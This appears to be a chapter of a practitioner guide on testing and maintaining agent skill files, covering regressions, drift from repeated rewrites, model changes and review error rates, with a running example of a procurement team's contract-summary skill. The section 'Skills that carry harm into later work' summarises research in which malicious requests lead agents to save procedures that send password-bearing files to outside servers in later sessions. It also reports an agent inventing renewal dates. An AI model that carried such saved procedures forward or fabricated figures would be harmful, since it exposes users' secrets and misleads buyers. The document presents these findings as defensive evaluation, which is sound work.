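*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) gives the fullest count of regressions in office work. It tested three agents, each pairing a model with a harness, on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits. Each agent attempted every task without skills and then with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. The libraries came from three skill-writing tools, all given the same analysis of the agent's earlier failures.

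Every library caused regressions, which are tasks an agent solved without skills but failed with them. Altogether there were 553 gains and 324 regressions, so the regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. The table adds up the three libraries for each agent. The last column, calculated from the paper's pass rates, shows regressions as a share of the tasks the agent solved without skills.

| Tasks | Agent | Gains | Regressions | Regression rate |
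| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury questions | OpenCode, MiniMax-M2.7 | 45 | 31 | 22% |
| | Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 44 | 37 | 24% |
| | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 13 | 6% |
| Spreadsheet edits | OpenCode, MiniMax-M2.7 | 155 | 115 | 15% |
| | Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 88 | 73 | 9% |
| | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 188 | 55 | 7% |

After correction for multiple testing, only three of the 18 comparisons showed a clear net benefit, and all three involved Claude Code working on spreadsheets.

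These rates probably overstate the harm. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the regressions and gains are ordinary variation between runs. The GPT-5.4-mini agent had 88 gains and 73 regressions on spreadsheet tasks, even though it opened a skill file on at most 1% of them. At least 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions were grading errors, because the grader couldn't calculate some modern formulas and marked correct answers as wrong. Random variation affects the net figures less because it tends to add equally to gains and regressions.

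### Three ways a skill can do harm

Tank and Nama compared the traces to find out why the regressions happened. Their explanations are useful to a team reviewing its own failures, although only one author assigned the labels.

A skill can change an agent's behaviour just by being installed, because the agent always sees its name and description. In one task, the Claude agent had to calculate an average customs duty rate. Without skills, it correctly answered 37.708%. With each of the three libraries installed, it answered 38.757%, although it hadn't opened any skills. All three sets of descriptions mentioned "revised" figures, and the agent may have looked for one. Tank and Nama call this osmosis and attribute 14 of the 81 regressions on the Treasury questions to it. They believe descriptions help more often than they harm.

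The agent will therefore see the contract skill's description when it drafts a press release. The team should add a few unrelated jobs to the test. If the agent does worse on one of them, Tank and Nama suggest comparing three conditions: no skill, the description alone, and the full skill.

More often, in 59 of the 81 regressions, the agent did open the skill and followed its procedure to the wrong input. One question asked how much US spending on public works had changed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the MiniMax agent subtracted 407 from 549 and got the right answer, 142. With a skill about navigating documents, it used 949 instead of 549 for 1934 and got 542. The subtraction was right both times, so extra instructions about arithmetic wouldn't have helped.

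A procedure can also lead the agent to skip a check it would otherwise have made. When a question asked for the absolute size of a percentage change, the agent answered 4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them. Rereading the question before answering would have caught the minus sign. However, the evidence for this cause is thin. Tank and Nama counted only three regressions on the Treasury questions that involved a lost check, and all three also involved a misread input. They classified the minus sign error as a misread input too.

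### Inspecting the four losses

The procurement team now reads the traces of the four contracts that the agent passed without the skill and failed with it.

| Contract | What happened with the skill | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning services | The contract has no end date, but the agent invented a renewal date so that it could subtract the notice period. | The procedure overrode the agent's reading. |
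| Courier services | The same. | The same. |
| Data hosting | Two signed amendments conflict. The agent reported the later one and left "Needs review" empty. | The procedure displaced a comparison the agent had made without it. |
| Office plants | One of three runs passed, compared with two of three without the skill. | Probably chance. |

An average would have hidden the first two failures, which have the same cause and will recur with every open-ended contract. The third is dangerous because a buyer would see no sign of the conflict. The team shouldn't adopt the skill as it is, but it has no reason to discard the ten gains.

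*GRASP* handles this situation by asking the model that writes the skills to narrow the conditions under which a skill applies or to add a guard clause, and it keeps the revision only if it scores better. The colleague does the same by hand:

```
5. If the contract has no fixed renewal or end date, say so and give the notice period. Do not calculate a deadline.
6. If signed documents conflict, list the conflict under "Needs review".
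```

The 50 contracts are no longer held out, because she used four of them to write the instructions. Those four become permanent regression checks, and the new test uses 50 of next month's contracts. Suppose the revised skill has nine gains and one regression on these, a net gain of 16 points with *p* about 0.02. The regression is on a badly scanned contract, which the colleague records as a known weakness, and the team adopts the skill.

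If the second test had again shown 10 gains and 4 regressions, the right decision would depend on how many of the summaries the team reviews. A team that checks every page against the contract could try the skill for a month and keep counting gains and regressions. A team that checks only a sample should hold off on using it, because most of the regressions would reach the buyers.

### Held-out tests, trained selectors and human approval

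A test with 300 runs is practical for a skill that changes once a month, but not for an agent that rewrites its skill after every task. *EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds, heats or cleans objects by typing commands. After each attempt, a model rewrote the skill based on that run alone. Of 1,137 rewrites, 42.2% scored lower than the version they came from, 50.0% scored higher and the rest tied. A model specially trained to write skills did little better, with 40.0% of its 900 rewrites scoring lower.

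The 42.2% doesn't mean that so many rewrites did real harm. The agent attempted each of 100 test tasks once per version, so a difference of a few points could be luck, and nearly half of all rewrites would score lower even if none had any effect. Only 7.7% lost 10 points or more. What happened when the agent went on to use its rewritten skills is more informative:

| How the agent chose between the old and new skill | Average success |
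| --- | --- |
| It had no skill | 36.7% |
| It adopted every rewrite | 45.5% |
| An untrained model judged the two texts | about 45.5% |
| A trained selector judged the two texts | 56.5% |

The selector is a small model that reads the two versions and a description of the type of task, and picks one. Wang, Bai and colleagues trained it on pairs of skills whose measured success rates differed by at least 10 points. It chose correctly between a skill and a rewrite of it 86.3% of the time. It accepted about 43% of the rewrites, while the untrained judges accepted around 70%, and their choices worked no better than accepting every rewrite.

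The household results come from agents running two very small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the untrained judge was also the 4B model. A leading model might judge skills much better. The household simulation is also far from office work. The selector still gave the best results in a science simulation and on programming problems, but the gains over having no skill were smaller there (from 10.2% to 15.3%, and from 26.1% to 28.4%). It couldn't improve results on types of task where written skills didn't help. In one household task, the 8B agent's success rate was 61.1% without a skill and 50.0% with the selector's choices.

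Human approval is the most common safeguard and the least measured. *SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent Cloud that revises customer support skills automatically but requires a person to approve each revision before it goes into production. An automatic inspector first compares the revision with the original skill and the previous version to catch lost facts and new errors. On held-out support tickets, the success rate rose from 30.0% to 81.8% over four rounds, but between 21% and 28% of the tickets that passed after one round failed after the next. Yan and colleagues don't report how often the approvers were right. The tickets had also needed a human agent, so the results are weak evidence about routine questions that the original skill already answered well.

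| Method | Cost | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out test | For 50 contracts, about 300 runs per change, plus an answer key | Measures the actual work, but a small set leaves a lot to chance |
| Trained selector | 24 milliseconds per decision, after an expensive setup | 86% correct on rewrites in one simulated household, unknown for contracts |
| Human approval | A few minutes for a short skill | Unknown; a person can recognize a false rule but can't see how the agent will apply it |

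The selector would take the procurement team too much work to set up. Scoring the 2,037 household rewrites on 100 tasks each took more than 200,000 attempts, and the team would have to repeat that work with contracts. It makes more sense to run a held-out test and then have a person decide after reading both the skill and the list of regressions.

Huang and colleagues argue that rejecting changes on noisy scores also does harm. They looked at two other systems that accept or reject each change after one attempt per task, and found that every rejection was decided by a difference of two tasks or fewer. A second round of attempts could have reversed any of them. Their system accepts every new set of skills, keeps the old sets, and lets the model that writes the skills undo a change that turns out badly. On 104 held-out spreadsheet tasks with three attempts each, its final skills passed 126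 of 312 attempts, while the set with the best validation score would have passed 111.

This is a good argument for repeating runs and against treating a small drop in the score as proof of harm. But a bad skill only spoiled practice attempts in their experiments, while for the procurement team it would spoil summaries that buyers use. The team can experiment freely on old contracts, as long as it tests the version that will go into use.

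### Owners, versions and a way back

Every adopted skill needs an owner. In the NVIDIA study, 97.2% of the skills didn't name an author in the file header, though some of those teams may keep the name elsewhere. If a buyer reports a strange deadline, the owner must have the authority to change the instruction that day. Only the owner should be able to publish a new version, so that two colleagues don't make conflicting edits without telling each other.

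The colleague's note on the evidence for each line can become part of a short record beside each version:

| Entry | Contract summary skill, version 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The colleague who edited it, with a named deputy |
| Tested with | The exact model version, harness and other installed skills |
| Evidence for line 1 | Contract A, where the agent missed an amendment, and the schedules in B and C |
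| Evidence for line 5 | The cleaning and courier contracts |
| Test result | 50 new contracts, 9 gains, 1 regression |
| Known weakness | Poor scans |
| Previous version | No skill (version 1 failed its test) |

The evidence entries matter most when somebody wants to shorten the skill. Line 5 looks needlessly detailed to anyone who hasn't seen the cleaning contract, and without the record a colleague might delete it. The record also shows when a result is out of date. Kevin and colleagues warn that a model update can silently break a skill that used to work, so the team should repeat the paired test whenever the model or harness changes.

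A **rollback**, or return to an earlier version, should take minutes. The team keeps every version of the whole folder, including scripts and templates, because old instructions may not work with a new script. It decides in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as two serious errors that reviewers trace to the same line. If the model has changed since the old version was in use, that version needs to be retested, and until then people can write or fully check the affected summaries.

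Each summary should carry the version number of the skill that produced it. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers discover after three weeks that line 6 of the skill makes the agent ignore a certain kind of schedule. The team restores the previous version, searches for the 150 summaries written with the faulty one, and picks out the 12 whose contracts have such a schedule. They recheck those 12, starting with any contract whose notice deadline is close. This takes six hours, compared with 75 for all 150.

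## How instructions and outputs drift over repeated updates

The procurement team's six-line skill passed its test, but people will soon start editing it. Buyers will ask for changes, new kinds of contract will arrive, and someone will eventually ask a model to tidy up the wording. A year later, the agent's summaries could be worse than when the team adopted the skill, even if every edit looked sensible.

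Instructions and outputs drift over repeated updates for four likely reasons. A model may lose important details when it rewrites the instructions, or people may add so many small fixes that they interfere with each other. The provider may change the model the agent runs on. Reviewers may get used to the agent's work and begin to expect less of it. There is good experimental evidence on rewriting, some on small fixes and model changes, and only indirect evidence on reviewers.

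### Thirty rewrites without feedback

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps revising a skill without trying it out. They gave each of six models a set of expert-written skills, with a one-sentence description of each topic, and told it to identify problems and improve the text. Each model then kept rewriting its own latest version, for 30 rounds in all. It had no tasks to practise on and no feedback on whether each version was better or worse than the last. Afterwards, each model worked as an agent with the skills it had rewritten.

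On the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, the average pass rate was 7.1 percentage points below its original level after one rewrite, 10.9 points below after five and 14.6 points below after thirty. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gained 2.3 points from the first rewrite, but after thirty rewrites all six models were between 10.3 and 23.0 points below their original scores.

Accuracy also fell on 760 logic questions and 1,100 medical calculations, where the model had the skill in its prompt and answered in one step. After 30 rewrites of the skills, the model was about as accurate on the logic questions with them as with no skill. On the medical calculations it was slightly less accurate with them, averaging 78.7% compared with 81.1% with no skill.

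Most of these figures come from one run per task, so the results for individual models are rough. GPT-5.6-Luna lost 23.0 points in the main SkillsBench test but an average of 13.2 when the researchers repeated the whole evaluation 16 times. The rewritten skills did worse in all 16 repeats, so the decline itself is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The largest losses came from the service policies of an airline and a retailer, which resemble office rules. Thirty rewrites cut GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate on customer requests from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. The test covered only two models and two policies, but the result matters for a team that keeps its rules in a text file.

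### What the rewrites removed

To find out what had gone missing, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries and paragraphs, and used a model grader to count how many of the ten skills contained each item. If none did, the model probably wouldn't have written that item by itself.

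After 30 rounds, an average of 23.1% of those items survived across the three benchmarks, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten. Two other model graders found similarly large gaps in a sample of the tasks. Lost items rarely came back. On SkillsBench, of the items that disappeared in the first rewrite, only 6% of those the model wouldn't have written were present again at round 30, compared with 30% of the others.

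A model would probably check for amendments even if the contract skill didn't mention them. It might not look for the liability cap in a schedule at the back, which the team learned to do only after finding two wrong summaries. Repeated rewriting would be more likely to remove the instruction about the liability cap than the one about amendments. Using a different model for the rewriting may not help much, because the six models tended to leave out the same items.

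These results show that specialist items disappeared while performance fell, but the rewriting could have done other damage too. To test whether the missing items mattered, Guo and colleagues started with the round-30 skills and removed any sentences that contained weakened or altered versions of the lost items. They then restored the expert's original text for those items in three ways and ran the agents again.

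| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| With lost items the model wouldn't have written | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| With the other lost items | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| With all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items that the model wouldn't have written recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. This supports the claim that losing these items caused much of the decline. However, more of them had been lost and then restored. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the published figures imply roughly 2,500, compared with 1,600 of the others, so some of the difference could come from the amount of text restored.

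A second experiment dealt with this by deleting about the same number of words from the original skills. Deleting items the model wouldn't have written lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6 points. The experiment covered two models with one run per task, and for GPT-6.1-Sol the gap between the two deletions was only two tasks out of 87. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the specialist items matter, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

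### Marking the important lines

If rewriting tends to remove these items, it may be better to leave the text alone and point them out. SkillDiff, a method from Guo and colleagues, keeps the expert's wording unchanged. It finds the items that appear in none of the model's ten skills, puts the tag "[FOCUS]" in front of each, and adds a request that the agent include them in its plan as written.

All six agents scored higher with the tags, with gains ranging from 1.1 points (one task) to 12.6 and averaging 4.8. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on the same skills varied between repeats with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so most of the individual gains could be chance. The improvement across all six agents is stronger evidence. But the researchers don't report a test with tags on randomly chosen lines, so the benefit may come partly from asking the agent to read the skill carefully.

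The procurement team doesn't need the full method for six lines. It can ask a model to write ten contract summary skills from the topic alone. Any of the team's lines that appear in none of the ten are the ones to protect in later edits.

### Rewriting with feedback

The 30-round study deliberately excluded feedback, so it doesn't measure what happens when a team tests each new version and reverts if the results are worse. A sensible team would have stopped after the first 7-point loss. The study is a warning about the common shortcut of asking a model to "clean up" a skill and saving the answer without testing it.

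Revision can help a great deal when agents get feedback. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their skills up to five times after failing a task, with a pass or fail result each time. The share of tasks the agents solved was 25.6 to 30.4 percentage points higher than with their initial skills. But they revised and tested each skill on the same task and stopped at the first pass, so this doesn't show that the skills would work on new tasks.

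Trying again also accounts for some of the gain. In the repeated runs of the 30-round study, GPT-5.6-Luna passed 39.9% of the tasks in an average run with the expert's skills. Given 16 attempts with the same skills, it passed an estimated 75.3% at least once.

An agent that learns from real attempts can still suddenly lose what it has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes while working on tasks in simulated everyday apps. After each task, a model rewrote all the notes. At step 60 they were 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. The researchers call this **context collapse**. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

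Their remedy is to store the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model proposes small additions or corrections, and an ordinary program merges them into the file, so the model never has to reproduce entries that should stay the same. The procurement team's numbered lines already work much the same way. The team could also have a script block any edit that removes more than, say, a fifth of the text until a person reviews it.

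Rewording instructions can lower some agents' performance even when the meaning stays the same. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had been trained together with their skills. In one setting, rewording the skills without changing their meaning lowered the score by 10.9 points. An office team normally uses a model that was never trained on the team's skill, so it has less reason to worry about rewording that preserves meaning.

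### Small fixes that pile up

A team can damage a skill through a series of small fixes, even if it never rewrites the whole skill. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a system where a strong model writes rules for a weaker agent. When the agent fails a task, the strong model attempts the same task, compares the two traces and writes or edits a rule. The agent then retries that task, and the system keeps the change only if the agent succeeds.

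The rules still deteriorated in three ways when the strong model couldn't see why earlier changes had been made. One was that the model kept changing a single rule to fit the latest case. The rule covered how to report numbers found in documents. After an answer of "10 mg", the model changed the rule to keep the unit. It then changed the rule to drop units because some questions already contained them, and changed it again after a case with a currency symbol. In the procurement team's skill, the same could happen to the rule for counting notice days if one supplier counts calendar days and the next counts working days.

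The rules also became bloated. For spreadsheet tasks, the system built up 50 rules totaling 2,930 words, including repairs tied to specific cells such as P6:Q6. When it had access to the edit history, it merged the same kind of evidence into 6 rules totaling 522 words.

Most worryingly, new fixes repeatedly overwrote useful rules. One rule explained how to calculate a bonus across several income bands. A later edit, made to fix a different calculation, turned that rule into general advice about writing code that runs. The edit solved the new task but weakened the bonus calculation.

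This could happen to line 5 of the contract skill, which tells the agent not to calculate a deadline for a contract with no end date. If a buyer complains that a summary has no deadline, a colleague might change the line to "Always give a notice deadline." That would fix the buyer's summary, but the agent would start inventing dates again for open-ended contracts.

The system ended up with 85 rules across five benchmarks and an average score of 58.7% without the edit history, compared with 38 rules and 66.8% with it. Each score is from a single run with a small model, and nearly all of the score gap comes from the spreadsheet and mathematics tasks. The two versions had five and four rules on mathematics, so bloat can't explain the gap there. The result supports keeping the team's record of the evidence for each line, as long as people read it before they edit.

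### Skills that carry harm into later work

A skill can also make the agent finish more work while teaching it to do something harmful. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to set up a step that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team server. The user also asks the agent to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent sends the files to the outside address again.

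One study tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. In each task sequence, the agent received alternating malicious and harmless requests, then three harmless tasks in a new session where only its saved skills carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. In most combinations, the agents also completed more of the harmless work than they did without saved skills, so a test that counted only finished tasks would have made these skills look good.

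The harm depended heavily on the malicious requests. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the new tasks, but in only 1.5% when the researchers replaced the malicious requests with harmless ones. In a separate test of two combinations, the rate was 16.0% even before any malicious requests and 35.3% after three, so the size of the risk is unclear. All the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

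An office could make a milder version of this mistake without malice. A buyer might ask the agent to email one summary to an outside adviser, and the agent might save "send the finished summary to the adviser" as part of the procedure. The summaries would still pass the team's rubric, which covers only their text. When testing a new version, the team should also check the trace for messages sent, files shared and records changed.

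Mao and colleagues checked skills both when the agent saved them and when it used them. In tests with one agent, this cut harmful behaviour in a new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a second version that tried to preserve the useful parts of each skill, the rate of harmful behaviour was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of harmless tasks.

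### When the provider changes the model

The agent can change even if nobody edits the skill. A **hosted model** runs on the provider's computers, and customers access it by name over the internet. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two changes a provider can make under the same name. It can change how it serves the model, for instance with new safety filters or default settings, or it can replace the model with a different one.

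*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that such changes happen. The researchers monitored 189 access points from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Their program sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. If the average probabilities shifted by more than their usual variation, something had probably changed. Such shifts occurred 0.8 to 2.2 times a year per access point at six of the providers, including Microsoft's Azure.

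The method is sensitive and costs about 14 cents a year per access point, but it can't show whether the agent's work got better or worse. A hardware change could also trigger it. For many models, these probabilities aren't available. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, only 23% of the access points that responded provided them.

Evidence of actual harm is patchier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. It also cites tests run two months apart on ChatGPT-5, under the same name, in which the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next.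 The researchers suspect a silent change by the provider, but a single failure could be normal variation between runs.

Announced changes are easier to prepare for. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide for companies, puts the usual life of a model version at 12 to 18 months. If this practitioner's estimate is roughly right, the procurement team will have to move its skill to a new model about once a year. A new model may follow the same instruction more literally or interpret a vague phrase differently. The team should choose a fixed model version if the provider offers one and repeat the paired test before each planned move.

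### When reviewers expect less

After reading thousands of the agent's summaries, a reviewer may come to see the agent's habits as the normal way to write a summary. The studies of criteria drift described earlier covered only single sessions, so they don't show whether, or how far, a team's standards slip over months.

Reusing accepted summaries as examples could add to the problem by making new summaries more alike. Zhang and colleagues describe a related effect in instructions, where automatic methods for improving prompts tend to produce short, generic texts and in one case repeatedly produced nearly the same sentence about creating unit tests. Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which texts passed from one model to the next drifted toward the models' own biases. Neither result shows that reused examples make finished office documents more alike, so for contract summaries this is only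 a plausible concern.

A consistent layout helps buyers, but summaries whose content is also similar can hide an unusual contract. If every example has a renewal date, the agent may be more inclined to invent one when a contract has none. The team can watch for this by counting exceptions. Suppose 24 of 200 summaries had an entry under "Needs review" in January and only 8 do in June, although the share of contracts with amendments hasn't changed. The contracts may have become simpler, but it is worth reading some of the amended ones to check.

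### Monitoring for drift

No single check covers all four causes, so the team needs several:

| Check | When | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the agent on 40 fixed contracts that have human drafts | Monthly, and after any change to the skill, model or harness | The agent makes more errors than before |
| Compare each expert rule with the edited skill | After every edit | A rule has become weaker or disappeared |
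| Write ten fresh human drafts of new contracts | Every three months | The fixed set is out of date, or the team has started to accept less |

For the fixed set, the team can reuse drafts from its earlier trial, but it should replace some of the easy contracts with contracts that are open-ended or have conflicting amendments. A script scores the must-pass entries against recorded answers, as in the paired test. The team also saves a copy of each contract folder, because a newly signed amendment would otherwise make the recorded answer wrong.

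*RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, also suggests counting how often two versions produce different types of outcome. For the contracts, these types could be "gives a deadline", "has no end date" and "needs review". If 6 of the 40 summaries change type after an update, the measure is 15%, and somebody reads those six. A change isn't necessarily bad. The measure misses errors that don't change the type, such as 90 days instead of 180, so the team still needs the recorded answers. *RADE* recommends testing on fresh cases as well as the fixed set, because the work changes over time.

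Comparing the expert rules one by one takes a few minutes for a short skill. Suppose a model has tidied the contract skill:

| Rule in version 2 | Text after the edit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open every signed document, including schedules. | "Review all relevant documents." | Weakened |
| Ignore unsigned drafts. | None | Missing |
| Where a signed amendment changes a clause, report the amended text. | "Report clauses as changed by signed amendments." | Kept |
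| Without a fixed end date, do not calculate a deadline. | "Always state the notice deadline." | Changed |

The new text reads well and covers the same topics, so a colleague skimming it might approve it, and a program that measures overall similarity might not flag it. In the 30-round study, the average distance between the rewritten skills and the models' own writing barely changed after round five, but the pass rate kept falling.

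The fresh human drafts should come from someone who hasn't spent months reading the agent's summaries, because anyone who has may have picked up the agent's habits. If the new drafts often mention price increases on renewal and the agent's summaries never do, the buyers can decide whether the agent should include them. Ten drafts at three hours each take 30 hours of staff time, which is a lot for a small team. But without fresh drafts, the team would only be comparing the agent's work with older work of the same kind.

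### Telling a bad month from a decline

Suppose the agent normally passes 85% of the 40 fixed contracts, or 34 of them, and one month it passes 30, or 75%. (These figures are illustrative.) The standard error shows how much a score typically varies by chance. For a pass rate *p* on *n* contracts it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so here it is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 40) ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

The bad month is 10 points below the baseline, or about 1.8 standard errors. An agent that hasn't changed would do this badly or worse about 7% of the time. Over 12 monthly checks, it would have about a 57% chance of at least one such month, so a team that rewrote its skill after every bad month would often be reacting to random variation.

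If the agent scores 75% three months in a row, it has passed 90 of 120. The standard error for 120 results is about 3.3 points, so this score is about three standard errors below the baseline. Chance alone would produce a total this low only about three times in 1,000.

This calculation assumes the 85% is exact. If it came from a single run of the 40 contracts, it could easily be too high, and the same three months of results would be only about 1.3 standard errors below it. The team should run the set about ten times before monitoring begins. This takes the agent around 33 hours, and very little staff time if a script scores the entries.

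Waiting three months would also give the team about 60 extra faulty summaries if the agent's true pass rate on its regular work has dropped by 10 points. It makes more sense to run the fixed set twice more right after the first bad month, which takes under seven hours. These repeats can show whether the agent has got worse on the 40 contracts, but not how much worse it has got on others. The team should also look at which contracts fail. If the same four new failures appear in every run, they probably have a common cause.

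### Finding the cause

If the decline is real, the team changes one thing at a time to find out where it came from:

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the fixed set on today's model with the skill version used for the baseline | The score returns to about 85% | Later edits to the skill |
| The same test | The score stays near 75% | A change to the model or harness |
| Have reviewers regrade old summaries, mixed with new ones and without dates | They approve pages they used to reject | A looser standard |

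A looser standard can't lower the script's scores, since the recorded answers stay the same. Regrading matters for the items that people judge, such as whether the page explains legal terms. It's normal for a few verdicts to change even when the standard hasn't.

If later edits caused the decline, the team can go back to the earlier version of the skill and reintroduce the edits in small groups, testing each group. If the model changed, the old model may no longer be available. The team then has to adapt the skill to the new model or switch to a different one.

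## Calculating the reliability and cost of the whole process

The procurement team has now measured its agent, its reviewers and its instructions separately. Buyers get the combined result, a folder of 200 released summaries, some of which may be wrong. An agent that makes few mistakes can still leave more errors in that folder than a less accurate agent if reviewers miss most of its mistakes.

### From the agent's defects to the buyers' defects

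The **escaped-defect rate** is the share of all summaries that still contain a serious error after review. If *d* is the share of the agent's summaries with a serious error and *m* is the share of those that reviewers miss, the rate is *d* × *m*.

Suppose 20% of the 200 summaries have a serious error, or 40 of them. If reviewers miss 25%, 10 bad summaries reach the buyers, a rate of 5%. If reviewers miss 60%, the number is 24, or 12%. An agent with half as many defects and the same inattentive reviewers would have a rate of 6%, still slightly worse than the first agent with the careful reviewers. (All the team's figures here are illustrative.)

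A miss rate of 60% is plausible. In a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to recognize 69.4% of silent defects in the first round and 45.7% in the second. Contract errors may be easier or harder to spot, so the team has to measure *m* with its own planted errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes counting the planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. The team can do the same by planting its errors before the scripts and the model grader run.

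Finding an error doesn't guarantee a correct repair. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of benefit payments, treats detection and correction as separate steps. Its main scenario assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. If the team's reviewers notice 75% of bad summaries and repair 80% of those properly, they fix 60% of bad summaries. The real *m* is then 40%, and the escaped-defect rate is 8% instead of 5%.

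The miss rate can also rise when the agent improves. Suppose 20 of the 40 bad summaries have obvious errors and 20 have subtle ones, and reviewers miss one of the first group and nine of the second. A new model then eliminates 16 of the summaries with obvious errors. The agent's defect rate falls from 20% to 12%, but about nine bad summaries still reach the buyers, because reviewers were already catching nearly all the errors the new model avoids.

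### When escaped defects feed the next cycle

An escaped defect can do further damage if the team uses the faulty summary as a model for its instructions. As a simple illustration, assume that each escaped defect causes, on average, one further defect in the next cycle. If *b* is the defect rate the agent would have without this effect, then

*d*(next) = *b* + *m* × *d*.

The rate stops changing when *d*(next) equals *d*. Solving *d* = *b* + *m* × *d* gives *d* = *b* / (1 − *m*). With *b* at 10%, the agent's defect rate develops like this:

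| Cycle | Reviewers miss 25% | Reviewers miss 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 21.8% |
| Settled rate | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| Escaped defects at the settled rate | 3.3% | 15.0% |

Weaker reviewers, who miss errors 2.4 times as often, eventually let through 4.5 times as many defects because the agent they review also makes more mistakes.

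The model assumes that *b* and *m* stay constant, that an escaped defect affects only the next cycle, and that it causes one more defect on average. The figure of one keeps the arithmetic simple and doesn't come from a study. If each escaped defect causes *k* others on average, the rate settles at *b* / (1 − *k* × *m*), as long as *k* × *m* is below 1. With *k* = 0.2 and a 60% miss rate, the rate settles at only 11.4%. With *k* = 2 and the same miss rate, *k* × *m* is 1.2, so each cycle adds more defects than the last and the rate never settles. A team that doesn't reuse its outputs has *k* = 0, so its rate stays at 10%.

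The assumption about the next cycle is probably too optimistic, because a bad line in a skill stays until somebody removes it. If each escaped defect adds one defect to every later cycle, a 25% miss rate raises the agent's defect rate from 10% in the first cycle to 12.5%, 15.6%, 19.5% and then 24.4% in the fifth, and the rate keeps rising. Averages can also mislead, because most escaped defects may cause no others, while one that leads to the instruction "write 'not found' if no clause is headed 'Limitation of liability'" could spoil dozens of summaries in a month.

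The team can lower *m* through better review. It can lower *k* by rechecking summaries before learning from them and by testing each new instruction on held-out contracts. Lowering *k* is often a better use of time, because rechecking a few summaries is quick and much of the benefit carries over to every later month. Corrections can also lower *b* over time if they lead to good instructions, but this model leaves out that effect.

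### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The defect rate is an average, so two agents with the same rate can differ a lot in consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested consistency with ThinkingBox-Bench, the business support tasks mentioned earlier. They ran 18 models on 507 tasks, 20 times each. The agent talked to a simulated customer or employee, and a run failed if the agent missed a required change to the records or made one it shouldn't have. A few tasks also had requirements for the agent's final message.

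| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average pass rate, but Opus passed nearly twice as many tasks in all 20 runs. If a model had a 65% chance of passing every task, it would pass all 20 runs on about one task in 5,500. The actual numbers of tasks passed in all 20 runs are much higher because models pass some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever. Opus passed some runs and failed others on 160 tasks, compared with 334 for GPT-5.4.

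Consistent failures are easier to plan around than random ones. If an agent always fails on leases, the team can have people summarize the leases. If it fails on a random third of all contracts, reviewers have to check every contract equally carefully.

The paper's headline figures for 20 successes in a row are higher than these counts for most models. For Kimi-K3 it reports 17.6%, while 68 of 507 tasks is 13.4%. The figures are higher because the researchers raised each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 passes out of 20 still adds 0.36 of a task to the total.

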